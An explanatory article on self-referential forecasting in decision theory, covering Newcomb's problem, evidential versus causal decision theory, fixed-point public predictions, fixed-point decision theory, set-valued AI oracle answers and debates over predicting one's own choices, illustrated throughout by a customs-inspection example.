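# Self-referential prediction in decision theory: forecasting an authority whose response depends on your own choice

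## A forecast that depends on the choice it is meant to inform

In decision theory, a self-referential forecast is one whose correct value depends on the choice it is meant to inform. Such forecasts arise when an agent has to predict how an authority will respond, and that response partly determines the consequences of her choice. The authority may be an inspector, a court, a regulator or, in philosophers' more fanciful examples, a being that predicts human choices. A taxpayer deciding how much income to report, for instance, wants to know how likely an audit is. If the tax office chooses its audits by guessing who will under-report, that likelihood depends partly on how much she decides to report.

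Much of the philosophical work on the subject goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes that Robert Nozick published in 1969. Economists have studied inspectors and the people they inspect as opponents in a game. Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that change the outcomes they forecast.

### Acts, states and expected cost

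An act is something the agent can do, a state is a way the world might be that affects how the act turns out, and the two together produce an outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and it will either rain or stay dry. She assigns each outcome a number, called its utility: 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for staying dry with her hands free. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. These weighted averages are expected utilities, and the standard advice is to choose the act with the highest one. When the outcomes are losses, it is simpler to minimize expected loss, which is the same calculation with the signs reversed.

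Suppose a trader is bringing a shipment through customs. If she declares it, she pays 40 whether or not the authority inspects it. If she hides it, she pays 100 if the authority inspects it and nothing otherwise.

| | Authority inspects | Authority does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | 40 | 40 |
| Hide | 100 | 0 |

If p is the probability of an inspection, hiding has an expected cost of 100p, which is less than the 40 it costs to declare only if p is below 0.4. At p = 0.2 the expected cost of hiding is 20, so she should hide, and at p = 0.5 it is 50, so she should declare. These figures are averages over many shipments of the same kind, since she pays either 100 or nothing for any one hidden shipment.

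Neither act is cheaper in both columns, so she has to forecast. So far, p has been like the chance of rain, a number she looks up and puts into the calculation. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, but a customs office's response may depend on what the trader does, or on what the office thinks she will do.

### Three ways an inspection can depend on the choice

**The authority reacts to the act it observes.** In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He wrongly treats passing as independent of what he does, when studying makes it more likely. The remedy is to evaluate each act using the probability of each state given that act. For an authority's response, this means using a conditional forecast, which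 gives the probability of a response given a particular act, rather than an overall forecast, which averages over whatever the agent might do. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) credits the remedy to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The older framework of the statistician Leonard Savage had one probability for each state, and Jeffrey added a second table with a probability for each state given each act.

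Suppose that hiding leaves a trace because the lorry then weighs more than its papers allow. The guards at the gate open 70 per cent of such lorries and 10 per cent of the others. The trader's forecast of an inspection, given that she hides, is therefore 0.7. Hiding has an expected cost of 70, so she declares.

She would have chosen wrongly if she had used the overall forecast. If one trader in five hides, the guards open 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 of all lorries. A trader who uses 0.22 concludes that hiding has an expected cost of 22, hides, and takes on an expected cost of 70. The overall figure also changes with the share of traders who hide, from 0.1 if nobody does to 0.7 if everybody does, while the two conditional forecasts do not change. She can work out both before she decides, and her decision will not falsify either, so the self-reference does no harm in this case.

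Jeffrey's own examples have the same structure. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* includes one in which a nation is choosing whether to acquire nuclear weapons and knows that its rival will follow its lead. Disarming is 50 units of utility better than arming, whether there is war or peace. However, an advocate of deterrence puts the probability of war at 0.1 if both sides arm and 0.8 if both disarm. On those figures, arming has an expected utility of −10 and disarming −30. The reasoning isn't circular, though its conclusion is only as reliable as the advocate's two conditional forecasts.

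In another example, a dinner guest is choosing between white wine and red. He is 75 per cent confident that his host will pick the meat to suit the bottle. Given how much he would enjoy each pairing, white has an expected utility of 0.5 and red 0.75, so he brings red. This works because the host chooses the meat after seeing the bottle. Hosts usually choose earlier, and if this one had already put a chicken in the oven based on a guess about what the guest would bring, the guest would face a different decision problem.

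**The authority responds before the act, based on a prediction of it.** Customs offices can work like the second host. Suppose the office draws up its inspection list the night before, using what it knows about each trader. When a trader loads her lorry in the morning, the list already includes her name or leaves it out. Describing how such an office behaves requires a response rule, a function that gives the probability of each response for each act the office might predict. Two such rules will matter throughout.

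| | Inspects if it predicts hiding | Inspects if it predicts declaring |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion rule | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy-target rule | 0.1 | 0.7 |

One would expect a customs office to follow the suspicion rule. The easy-target rule is odder but not absurd. A short-staffed office that has to report a certain number of inspections may inspect the traders it expects to yield, because their crates take an hour to check, and avoid those who will dispute every box. An inspection costs a declaring trader nothing beyond her 40, so the rule mainly hurts traders whom the office wrongly expected to declare.

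The trader can still form a conditional forecast, but she now needs to know how well the office predicts. Suppose the office claims that its predictions come true nine times in ten. Schmidtz and Wright pass on a warning from the philosopher Isaac Levi that the probability that the agent does what the authority predicted is different from the probability that the authority predicted what the agent does. Suppose there are 100 traders. The office predicts that 10 will hide, and 9 of them do. It predicts that 90 will declare, and 81 of them do, while the other 9 hide. The office's claim is true of both predictions, but it predicted only 9 of the 18 traders who hid. Given that a trader hides, the chance that the office predicted it is therefore 0.5, and under the suspicion rule her conditional forecast of an inspection is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is exactly the break-even point. If she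 had used the office's 0.9 instead, she would have calculated 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64 and concluded that hiding was much worse than declaring.

Even if she has the right figure, it is unclear how she should use it. At the gate, hiding caused the inspection, but here it is only a sign of what the office predicted last night, so she has to ask what the office would have predicted if she had chosen otherwise. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), a game-theory paper, contrasts two answers to the corresponding question about Newcomb's problem. Some people hold the prediction fixed because it lies in the past. Others suppose that a reliable predictor would have foreseen the other choice too, so the prediction varies with the choice. Suppose the office never errs and follows the suspicion rule. If its prediction varies with her choice, hiding always costs 70. If the prediction is fixed,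 hiding costs 70 or 10, depending on a list she can no longer affect.

**The authority reacts to a published forecast or a general expectation.** Suppose that a trade journal prints the probability that customs will open a hidden shipment, and that both the traders and the customs office read it. The office follows the suspicion rule and has no other source for its predictions. If the journal prints 0.1, hiding costs 10, so the traders plan to hide. The office can do the same calculation, so it predicts hiding and inspects with probability 0.7, which means that publishing the forecast made it wrong. A rumour or a shared sense of what customs is currently like would have the same effect.

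Knowing the probability of an inspection given each act does not solve the trader's problem here. When the office works from last night's list, it has already made its prediction, even if she does not know what it is, but when it works from the forecast, there is nothing for the forecast to match until someone issues it. The forecaster has to find a number that will still be right after everyone has acted on it. This is called a consistent forecast or, in mathematics, a fixed point. Nothing so far guarantees that one exists, or that there is only one.

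### Evidential and causal expected cost

The problem of the list has divided decision theorists into two main camps. Both tell the agent to choose the act with the best expected outcome, but they disagree about which probability to use in calculating it.

The difference is easiest to see if we split up the agent's uncertainty as the philosopher David Lewis proposed. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend on what she does now. For the trader facing last night's list, two hypotheses matter, one in which the office predicted hiding and one in which it predicted declaring. Here k is a hypothesis, a is an act, C(a, k) is the expected cost of the act if the hypothesis is true, and the sum Σ runs over all the hypotheses. Under the suspicion rule, hiding costs 70 if the office predicted hiding and 10 if it predicted declaring.

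Evidential decision theory (EDT): expected cost of a = Σ P(k | a) × C(a, k)

Causal decision theory (CDT): expected cost of a = Σ P(k) × C(a, k)

The vertical bar means "given". An agent who follows EDT counts her own act as evidence about which hypothesis is true, while one who follows CDT leaves the probabilities of the hypotheses unchanged and counts only what the act would cause under each.

EDT and CDT give very different expected costs for hiding in the case of the hundred traders. Half of those who hide had been on the office's list of likely hiders, so EDT gives hiding an expected cost of 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40, the same as declaring. But the office predicted hiding for only 10 of the 100 traders. If a trader uses 0.1 as her probability for that prediction, before she leans toward either choice, CDT gives hiding an expected cost of 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 10 = 16, so she hides. At the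 gate, both formulas give 70, because the guards' habits are the only hypothesis considered and her act is no evidence about them. More generally, the two theories agree when the act is no evidence about the states and, within each state, the evidence about outcomes matches what the act would produce.

Evidence and influence usually occur together, so the distinction is easy to miss. A coin of unknown bias illustrates it. If the first toss lands heads, one should expect heads more strongly on the second, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, proposed that expected utility should be based on influence, because deliberation compares what will happen if one acts with what would happen if one did something else. He also saw that in real cases the link between act and outcome can be partly causal and partly merely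 evidential. The two parts may reinforce each other or cancel out. A customs office that keeps a list and also posts guards at the gate would be an example of such a mixed case.

CDT comes in several versions. Stalnaker's formula used the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do a, then s would happen". As Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, this version requires a definite fact about what would happen under each act, and there may be no such fact when the response is a matter of chance. Lewis's version requires only a definite chance, which suits an office that inspects with probability 0.7. Readers from statistics may prefer the notation in Sjölander (2026), *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. There, the EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among those who in fact choose a, and the CDT agent maximises E(U(a)),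 the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to a.

### Fixed facts and games

Some unknowns that bear on a choice do not raise these difficulties. For example, the trader may not know whether the scanner at the port is broken. Her choice neither affects whether it is broken nor gives her evidence about it, so she can estimate the probability and use the same estimate for both acts. Last night's list is also settled before she chooses, but it still raises the difficulties because her choice is evidence about what is on it.

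The subject also overlaps with game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes with respect to their preferences. In a game-theoretic model of inspection, the inspector has payoffs of her own, and the modeller uses them to work out when she will inspect. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys work of this kind, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may falsify data to conceal a violation.

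Using a response rule skips that step and takes the authority's behaviour as given, whatever the reasons behind it. The drawback is that an office whose interests change may well change its rule. But the analysis can then cover authorities that no one would model as rational players, such as the short-staffed office and the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who has no stake in the outcome. The two approaches overlap in what Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership, where the inspector announces a strategy and commits herself to it. A trader who believes the announcement can treat it as a response rule and has only her own costs left to weigh.

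## When such a forecast has a consistent answer

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, raised the trade journal's difficulty in 1928, when he argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), many of his contemporaries hoped to chart the course of the economy with the new statistics of the 1920s. Morgenstern objected that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity and so change the outcomes it predicted. He thought this set social events apart from natural ones, since publishing a weather forecast does not change the weather.

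In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a belief that starts out false leads people to act in ways that make it true. If enough depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. So a forecast can influence an outcome and still be correct.

### The two customs rules

Suppose every trader has the costs given earlier and the customs office again has no information except the journal. The traders' choices then depend on whether the printed figure is above or below the break-even point of 0.4.

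| Printed forecast | What traders do | Inspection rate, suspicion rule | Inspection rate, easy-target rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | All hide | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Above 0.4 | All declare | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Exactly 0.4 | Half hide, if they happen to split evenly | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under the suspicion rule, any forecast below 0.4 turns out too low and any forecast above 0.4 turns out too high, so only 0.4 can be correct. At 0.4, the traders are indifferent between hiding and declaring their shipments. If a share h of them hides, the office inspects at a rate of 0.7h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.6h, which equals 0.4 when h = 0.5. The journal's forecast of 0.4 is therefore correct only if exactly half of the traders hide. The office cannot tell from the journal which traders are hiding, so hidden and declared shipments face the same risk of inspection.

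The weak point is the even split, because indifferent traders have no reason to divide into equal halves. If 60 per cent of them hid, the rate would be 0.46. A single trader would have to toss a coin, and the office would have to know that she would. If she always decides without randomizing, the journal has no consistent forecast to print.

Under the easy-target rule, the journal has three consistent forecasts. If it prints 0.1, the traders hide, the office expects them to hide, and it inspects at a rate of 0.1. If it prints 0.7, they declare, the office expects that, and it inspects at a rate of 0.7. Printing 0.4 also works if half of them hide, but that balance is unstable. If 55 per cent hide instead, the rate falls to 0.37, hiding becomes cheaper than declaring, and the others have a reason to hide too. Under the suspicion rule, 55 per cent hiding would raise the rate to 0.43 and give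 some of the hiders a reason to declare.

In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) uses "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be jammed. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. The traders are trackers under the easy-target rule and hermits under the suspicion rule, because under suspicion hiding is safest when the office expects little hiding.

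### A line that has to cross the diagonal

Two papers published in 1954 gave a formal answer to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the candidate who is ahead or to the one who is behind. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which do not affect events, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public forecast could come true despite its effects. Both papers concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast.

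Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a picture of a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. The horizontal axis is the forecast q, and the vertical axis is the outcome R(q) that follows if someone publishes it. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, shows the outcome for each forecast. The line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere. At that point R(q) = q, so the forecast is consistent. With a single number to forecast, this is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends it to several numbers at once.

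The proof does not apply to the suspicion rule because the rule is not continuous. Its response is 0.7 until the forecast reaches 0.4, then drops to 0.1, so its graph jumps across the diagonal without touching it. Under a continuous rule, a slightly different forecast produces only a slightly different response. One person with two options cannot respond like that unless she randomizes, but a large population can if its members differ.

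Suppose that traders owe different duties, spread evenly between 30 and 50. A trader who owes 30 hides only if the forecast is below 0.3, while one who owes 50 hides if it is below 0.5. As the forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of traders who hide falls steadily from all to none. Over that range the suspicion rule gives R(q) = 1.6 − 3q, which equals q when q = 0.4. At that forecast half the traders hide, as before, but now they are the ones with duties above 40, so no trader has to decide by tossing a coin.

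With the same spread of duties, the line for the easy-target rule stays at 0.1 until the forecast reaches 0.3, climbs to 0.7 at 0.5 and stays there. It crosses the diagonal at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. A line that never falls must meet the diagonal somewhere, even if the line has jumps. It starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and an upward jump cannot take it from above to below. This is why the easy-target rule had consistent forecasts even when all the traders switched at the same point.

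The proof does not require repeated corrections to converge, because a forecaster who knows the line can solve R(q) = q before publishing anything. People who doubted that public forecasts could be correct used to point to a regress in which the forecaster corrects the figure for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the corrected figure, and so on for ever. Something like this does happen under the suspicion rule if the journal starts by printing 0.41. The rate turns out to be 0.37. If the journal then prints 0.37, the rate is 0.49, and printing 0.49 leads to 0.13. After that the rate alternates between 0.7 and 0.1, even though 0.4 was a correct forecast all along.

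Knowing the line takes a lot of information. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. In the customs case, if half the traders ignore the journal and always declare, the consistent forecast under the suspicion rule is 0.34 instead of 0.4. A journal that didn't know about these traders would print 0.4, and the actual rate would be 0.25.

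In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If a significant proportion of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe the forecast. If they are all trackers and fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible. In that case, the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility.

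A correct public prediction is harder to guarantee for a whole economy than for a single market. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative, though he cautioned that this was a conceptual result.

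### Does the theorem apply to people?

In the early 1980s, the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon's proof had no right to treat the variables as continuous, that pure mathematics cannot establish facts about society, even about what is possible, and that the proof was redundant because experience already shows that a published election forecast can come true. In *Spurious Mathematical Modelling* (1984), he complained that the success of mathematics in physics tempted social scientists to imitate it. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argued that the real burden of Simon's proof was "protosociological", not mathematical. Simon replied in the same issue of the journal *Inquiry* and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The dispute continued in 1998, when John D. Barrow insisted in a letter to Times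 Higher Education that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

Barrow is right about a single trader who never randomizes, but the objection loses most of its force in a large population. If there are a thousand traders, all with slightly different duties, each one who changes her mind moves the inspection rate by 0.6/1000 = 0.0006. The line is then a staircase with very small steps. It may jump over the diagonal without touching it, but some forecast will be within 0.0006 of the rate it produces, a gap smaller than the precision to which journals print probabilities. The proof needs many traders with different duties, because traders with identical duties would all switch together.

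Aubert's second objection is correct but limited. The theorem shows that a consistent forecast exists if responses are continuous, and only observation can show whether the responses of actual traders and officials are continuous. The charge of redundancy is weaker. A published poll may come true because few voters paid attention to it, which is no evidence about forecasts that people act on.

### Letting the agent choose her belief

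The proof does not limit the number of consistent forecasts. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Every degree of confidence is therefore consistent, including zero. Bob would presumably like to be confident, but the evidence alone does not favor one degree of confidence over another.

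Abram Demski proposed fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which builds on ideas he shares with Scott Garrabrant and others and allows Bob to choose. Agents in decision theory normally start with a set of probabilities. In FixDT, the agent starts with a function b, which takes any set of probabilities p she might adopt and returns the probabilities that would be right if she adopted it. For ordinary matters such as rain, b returns the same probabilities whatever she believes. She then has to satisfy two constraints.

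Epistemic constraint: b(p) = p, so that adopting the belief does not refute it.

Instrumental constraint: among the beliefs that pass, she adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

FixDT also requires b to be continuous, so that at least one belief is always consistent. Without this, an agent could have no consistent belief about a sentence such as "the probability of this sentence is below one half". If she gives it a probability below one half, it is true, and otherwise it is false. The suspicion rule has the same problem. The continuous version replaces the jump between true and false with a very steep slope, which represents a limit on how precisely she knows her own beliefs.

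Another advantage is that we don't need to treat acts separately from beliefs. If a robot's motor is wired to run whenever the robot is confident that the motor will run, the robot can start it by adopting that belief.

Suppose the office knows what the trader expects and predicts her act from that. Under the easy-target rule, she can consistently expect an inspection with probability 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7, with expected costs of 10, 40 and 40 respectively. Under FixDT, she should adopt 0.1 and hide. Under the suspicion rule, the only consistent belief is 0.4, and she expects to pay 40.

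The proposal works well in theory, where the trader already knows b, but it is much less clear how she could learn it. She sees how often the office inspects her shipments, but never what would have happened if she had believed something else. If she wrongly thinks that 0.7 is the only consistent belief, she will adopt it and declare, and the office will inspect 70 per cent of her shipments. Every year's figures will match her belief, so she will never discover that she could have been paying 10.

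The 0.4 solution is even harder to learn, because nearby beliefs move away from it. With the spread of duties described above, a general expectation of 0.45 produces a rate of 0.55, which moves expectations further from 0.4. Beliefs near 0.1 or 0.7 produce outcomes that move them closer to those values. An agent who learns from experience can therefore expect to find only the solutions that attract nearby beliefs, and these may be the bad ones.

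Some commentators are less worried by this. They see no harm in keeping to the attracting solutions, and point out that ordinary agents also leave most of their options untried without undermining decision theory. One suggested that an agent could locate a repelling solution by noticing that nearby beliefs all lead away from it. But exploring this way would require her to adopt some inconsistent beliefs, which the epistemic constraint forbids. Another question was how the agent arrives at her belief. She can't just start with any belief and keep correcting it, because it may never settle, and conditions that guarantee it settles will often leave only one solution and nothing to choose. FixDT therefore assumes that she can search through all the consistent beliefs, and a theory that treats deliberation as a gradual process is a different theory.

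### Reporting a set of values

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, wants the opposite of FixDT. The paper is about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, which some researchers hope will be safer than systems that act. If several answers would each come true once announced, an oracle that picks one is deciding what will happen. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 would come true if announced, and so would 0.8, though precariously.

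Heitzig rejects asking the oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, because somebody will read it, so the answer would describe the wrong situation. For example, if customs inspected 20 per cent of shipments when there was no forecast, printing 0.2 in the journal would lower the rate to 10 per cent under the easy-target rule.

He proposes that the oracle should report a set of probabilities C, chosen by a rule laid down in advance. Let f(C′) be the probability that results if people act on the set C′. Heitzig calls C strongly self-consistent if

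C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

In words, the set consists of the results of acting on each of its subsets. If a reader narrows the answer down and acts on what is left, the result still lies within the original set. The subsets include the empty set, and f(∅) is the baseline, the probability if the oracle gives no answer. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition. To build it, one starts with the baseline, adds the reaction to the baseline, then adds the reactions to every combination of those two, and continues, filling in limits where necessary. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that this smallest set exists, even if f is not continuous. The theorem requires only that enlarging a set never removes a reaction, which is true by construction.

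Under the suspicion rule, suppose that identical traders all switch at 0.4 and never toss coins, so that no single figure is consistent. Suppose also that the baseline is 0.2 and that people given several figures plan for the highest. The reaction to 0.2 is 0.7, and the reaction to 0.7 is 0.1. No new figures appear after that, so the answer is the set {0.1, 0.2, 0.7}. This answer is correct however the traders read it, as long as they and the office read it the same way, but it doesn't much help a trader decide whether to hide.

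Under the easy-target rule, Heitzig shows that if answers have to be intervals, the smallest one runs from the baseline to the consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach from there. This holds if the reaction to single figures is continuous and never falls as the figure rises, and if the reaction to a range always lies within the reactions to the figures in it. With varied duties and a baseline of 0.2, the oracle reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.2, which is entirely below 0.4, so a trader with a duty of 40 hides. With a baseline of 0.45, it reports 0.45 to 0.7, and she declares.

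The baseline therefore determines the answer. If it is 0.39, the answer runs from 0.1 to 0.39, and if it is 0.41, the answer runs from 0.41 to 0.7, so a tiny difference in what customs does without a forecast reverses the trader's decision. The same problem arises in Heitzig's startup example. With a baseline of 0.4, the smallest set includes 0.1 and leaves out both 0.8 and 0.9. He offers a variant that must include every consistent single figure, which in his example gives the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9. For the easy-target rule, the corresponding interval would run from 0.1 to 0.7. This treats all the solutions alike, but the interval has 0.4 in the middle, so it doesn't help the trader decide.

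Under the proposal, the oracle no longer makes the choice, but whoever writes the rule makes part of it by deciding between the smallest set and the even-handed one. Heitzig leaves open which is better. He also leaves open how an oracle could estimate the reaction to answers it never gives, and FixDT has the same gap in its evidence.

### Forecasting and deciding

If forecasts are judged by whether they match events, 0.1 and 0.7 are equally good under the easy-target rule. A forecaster can use evidence about traders and officials to rule out 0.2 and 0.6, which is ordinary forecasting. But that evidence doesn't favour 0.1 over 0.7, so a forecaster who publishes either one has chosen between them, even if the only motive is that a rate near zero is easier to predict accurately.

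Choosing among forecasts that would come true is different from misreporting. Imagine a news network that makes this choice when it forecasts bank runs, picking the forecast with the fewest runs. Its reporters notice that runs keep exceeding their figures by 5 per cent, and that each honest correction causes more runs. The managers tell them to report 10 per cent less than they believe. The network may prevent some runs this way, but its figures are no longer its real estimates, and viewers who find out will add the 10 per cent back.

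The journal could avoid choosing a figure by printing that the rate will be 0.1 if people expect 0.1, and 0.7 if they expect 0.7. That would be true, but each trader would then have to guess which figure the others and the office would act on. If the journal prints a single figure, someone has to choose it. Either figure would prove correct every time, but the traders' interests conflict with the office's. The traders pay 10 on average at 0.1 and 40 at 0.7, so a journal they owned would print 0.1, while one owned by a customs office in need of revenue would print 0.7.

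## Whether an agent can forecast a choice while making it

An agent who follows FixDT chooses what to believe about her own acts. Some philosophers hold that she should not have beliefs about how likely those acts are while she is still deciding between them. This matters to the trader because her forecast of an inspection may depend on a forecast of her own choice. If her probability of hiding the shipment is h, her overall probability that the guards at the gate will open her lorry is 0.7h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.6h. To calculate it, she needs a value for h, so she has to estimate how likely she is to hide the shipment before she has decided whether to.

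Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision maker assigns no probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended the same view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes the weak thesis that an agent who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of zero or one from the strong thesis that she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that even the weak thesis, worded this way, is false. He preferred to say that she should regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning one compatible with everything she fully believes. Most of the dispute is about the strong thesis.

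The strong thesis allows conditional forecasts, so the trader may keep her 0.7 and 0.1. But while she is deciding, she can't have an overall forecast of any event that depends on her act, including an inspection. If she puts the probability that the guards will open her own lorry at 0.22, then h = (0.22 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.2, so she has given herself a probability of hiding. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) describes a man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can have no opinion about how likely she is to worry.

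Levi applied the thesis only to the choice the agent is making now and allowed her to forecast her later choices. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* describes a man who wonders whether to phone his mother on Mother's Day, knowing that he will probably say something cruel to her. He can use that forecast to decide whether to call. Similarly, a trader deciding tonight whether to hide her goods can consider how likely she is to lose her nerve and confess if a guard questions her tomorrow.

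### Arguments against act probabilities

Spohn's simplest argument is that these probabilities would have no use. How much a decision maker likes each act depends on what she expects it to lead to and how much she would like the results, not on how likely she is to perform it. At the gate, for example, hiding has an expected cost of 70 whether the trader thinks she is 1 per cent or 99 per cent likely to hide. Since a decision model should contain only the beliefs and desires that show up in preferences and choices, Spohn concludes that it should leave act probabilities out. White adds that someone who expects to stay in bed can't sensibly treat that expectation as a reason for getting up. If it persuaded her to get up, she would no longer have grounds for expecting to stay in bed.

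The premise that these probabilities play no part in choice is widely accepted, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks them. Rabinowicz points out that she may have had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose, and asks why she should discard it today if it does no harm. Keeping it could even save her time, since she need not think long about an unattractive option she is very unlikely to take. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. On the orthodox view, how much we would like an event outside our control plays no part in our choices either, but we can still say which of two such events we would prefer.

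Spohn's other argument concerns bets. An agent's betting rate for an event is the price of a bet divided by its prize, when she is equally willing to buy the bet and to sell it. If she would buy or sell for 90 a ticket that pays 200 in the event of rain, her betting rate for rain is 0.45. As Hájek reconstructs it, the argument runs:

1. Whether a bet on one's own act is attractive depends only on the gain, which is the prize minus the price.
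2. It therefore doesn't depend on the price divided by the prize.
3. So there is no betting rate for one's own act.
4. A probability is a betting rate.
5. So there is no probability for one's own act.

Suppose someone at the gate offers the trader a ticket that costs 80 and pays 120 if she hides. Hiding would cost her 70 without the ticket, but the gain of 40 reduces that to 30, less than the 40 she would pay to declare. She buys the ticket and hides. If the ticket instead costs 40 and pays 60, its price is still two thirds of its prize, but the gain is only 20. Hiding would cost her 50, so she turns the ticket down and declares. She accepts one ticket and rejects the other even though both offer the same odds, so her response can't reveal a probability.

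Rabinowicz notes that the argument assumes she is sure to hide once she has bought the first ticket. If she had doubts, she might turn the ticket down despite the gain, since she would lose the 80 if she declared after all. She could be sure if she were certain of her own rationality, but the weak thesis rules that out if she can work out which act is rational. He repairs the argument by supposing only that she thinks she would probably hide. The offer of a ticket then raises her probability of hiding, so her willingness to buy can't measure the probability she had before it.

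The repaired argument also threatens to rule out forecasts of later choices, which Levi wanted to keep. We could avoid this by imagining a ticket that the agent forgets as soon as she buys it, so it can't affect what she does next week. That doesn't work for a choice she is making now, because she has no time to forget. Rabinowicz therefore accepts steps 1 to 3 in substance and rejects step 4. Probability measures how strongly someone believes something, and betting rates measure this poorly when the bet affects the event. Hájek makes the same point with an example about sleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would expect to lie awake.

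Rabinowicz describes a bet that would measure the probability of a present act. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the trader hides, and she agrees to a price before the other party decides whether she must buy the ticket or sell it. Because she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no reason to hide or to declare. If she judges it by the less favourable possibility, she will accept only a price of exactly 100h, since at any other price either buying or selling has an expected loss. He admits that such complete ignorance of the other party's intentions is rare, but the example shows that a belief about one's own act could, in principle, have some connection with betting.

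Levi's own argument starts from what a theory of choice is for:

1. Principles of rational choice must sometimes rule out an option that is available to the agent.
2. An option is not available to her if she is certain that she won't take it.
3. If she has probabilities for her options, they must give every irrational option a probability of zero.
4. In that case no irrational option is available, and the principles have nothing to rule out.
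5. So she has no probabilities for her options.

The third step depends on another bet. Suppose someone offers to sell the trader, for 100, a ticket that pays 100 if she declares. Buying the ticket and declaring costs her 40 altogether, while refusing it and hiding costs 70. Levi infers that she should be willing to pay the full 100 for the ticket, which means her betting rate for declaring is 1 and her probability of hiding is 0.

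Rabinowicz objects that this shows only that she would accept the ticket and the declaration together. If she had the slightest doubt that she would declare, she would refuse the ticket, since it could lose her 100 and could not gain her anything. He compares her to a driver behind a slow vehicle who would change lanes and accelerate, but would not accelerate if he might stay in his lane. Levi's reasoning also yields an absurd result when two acts are equally good, because it gives each a probability of 1.

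The second step is doubtful too, because it uses "available" in an unusual sense. As Hájek says, a diner who is certain that he will order red wine can still order white. A rational agent also doesn't have to be certain that she will choose rationally, and even if she is, she may not yet have worked out which choice is rational. An ideal agent might see the answer at once, but then she would have no need to deliberate.

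### Adam's bonus and Cassandra's warning

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, reaches a conclusion close to Levi's without relying on bets. He starts from the Liar paradox, the sentence "What I am saying now is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Developing an idea of Bertrand Russell's, he argues that the truth of this sentence depends on the truth of the sentence it describes, which is the same sentence, so the question of whether it is true is circular and never gets an answer.

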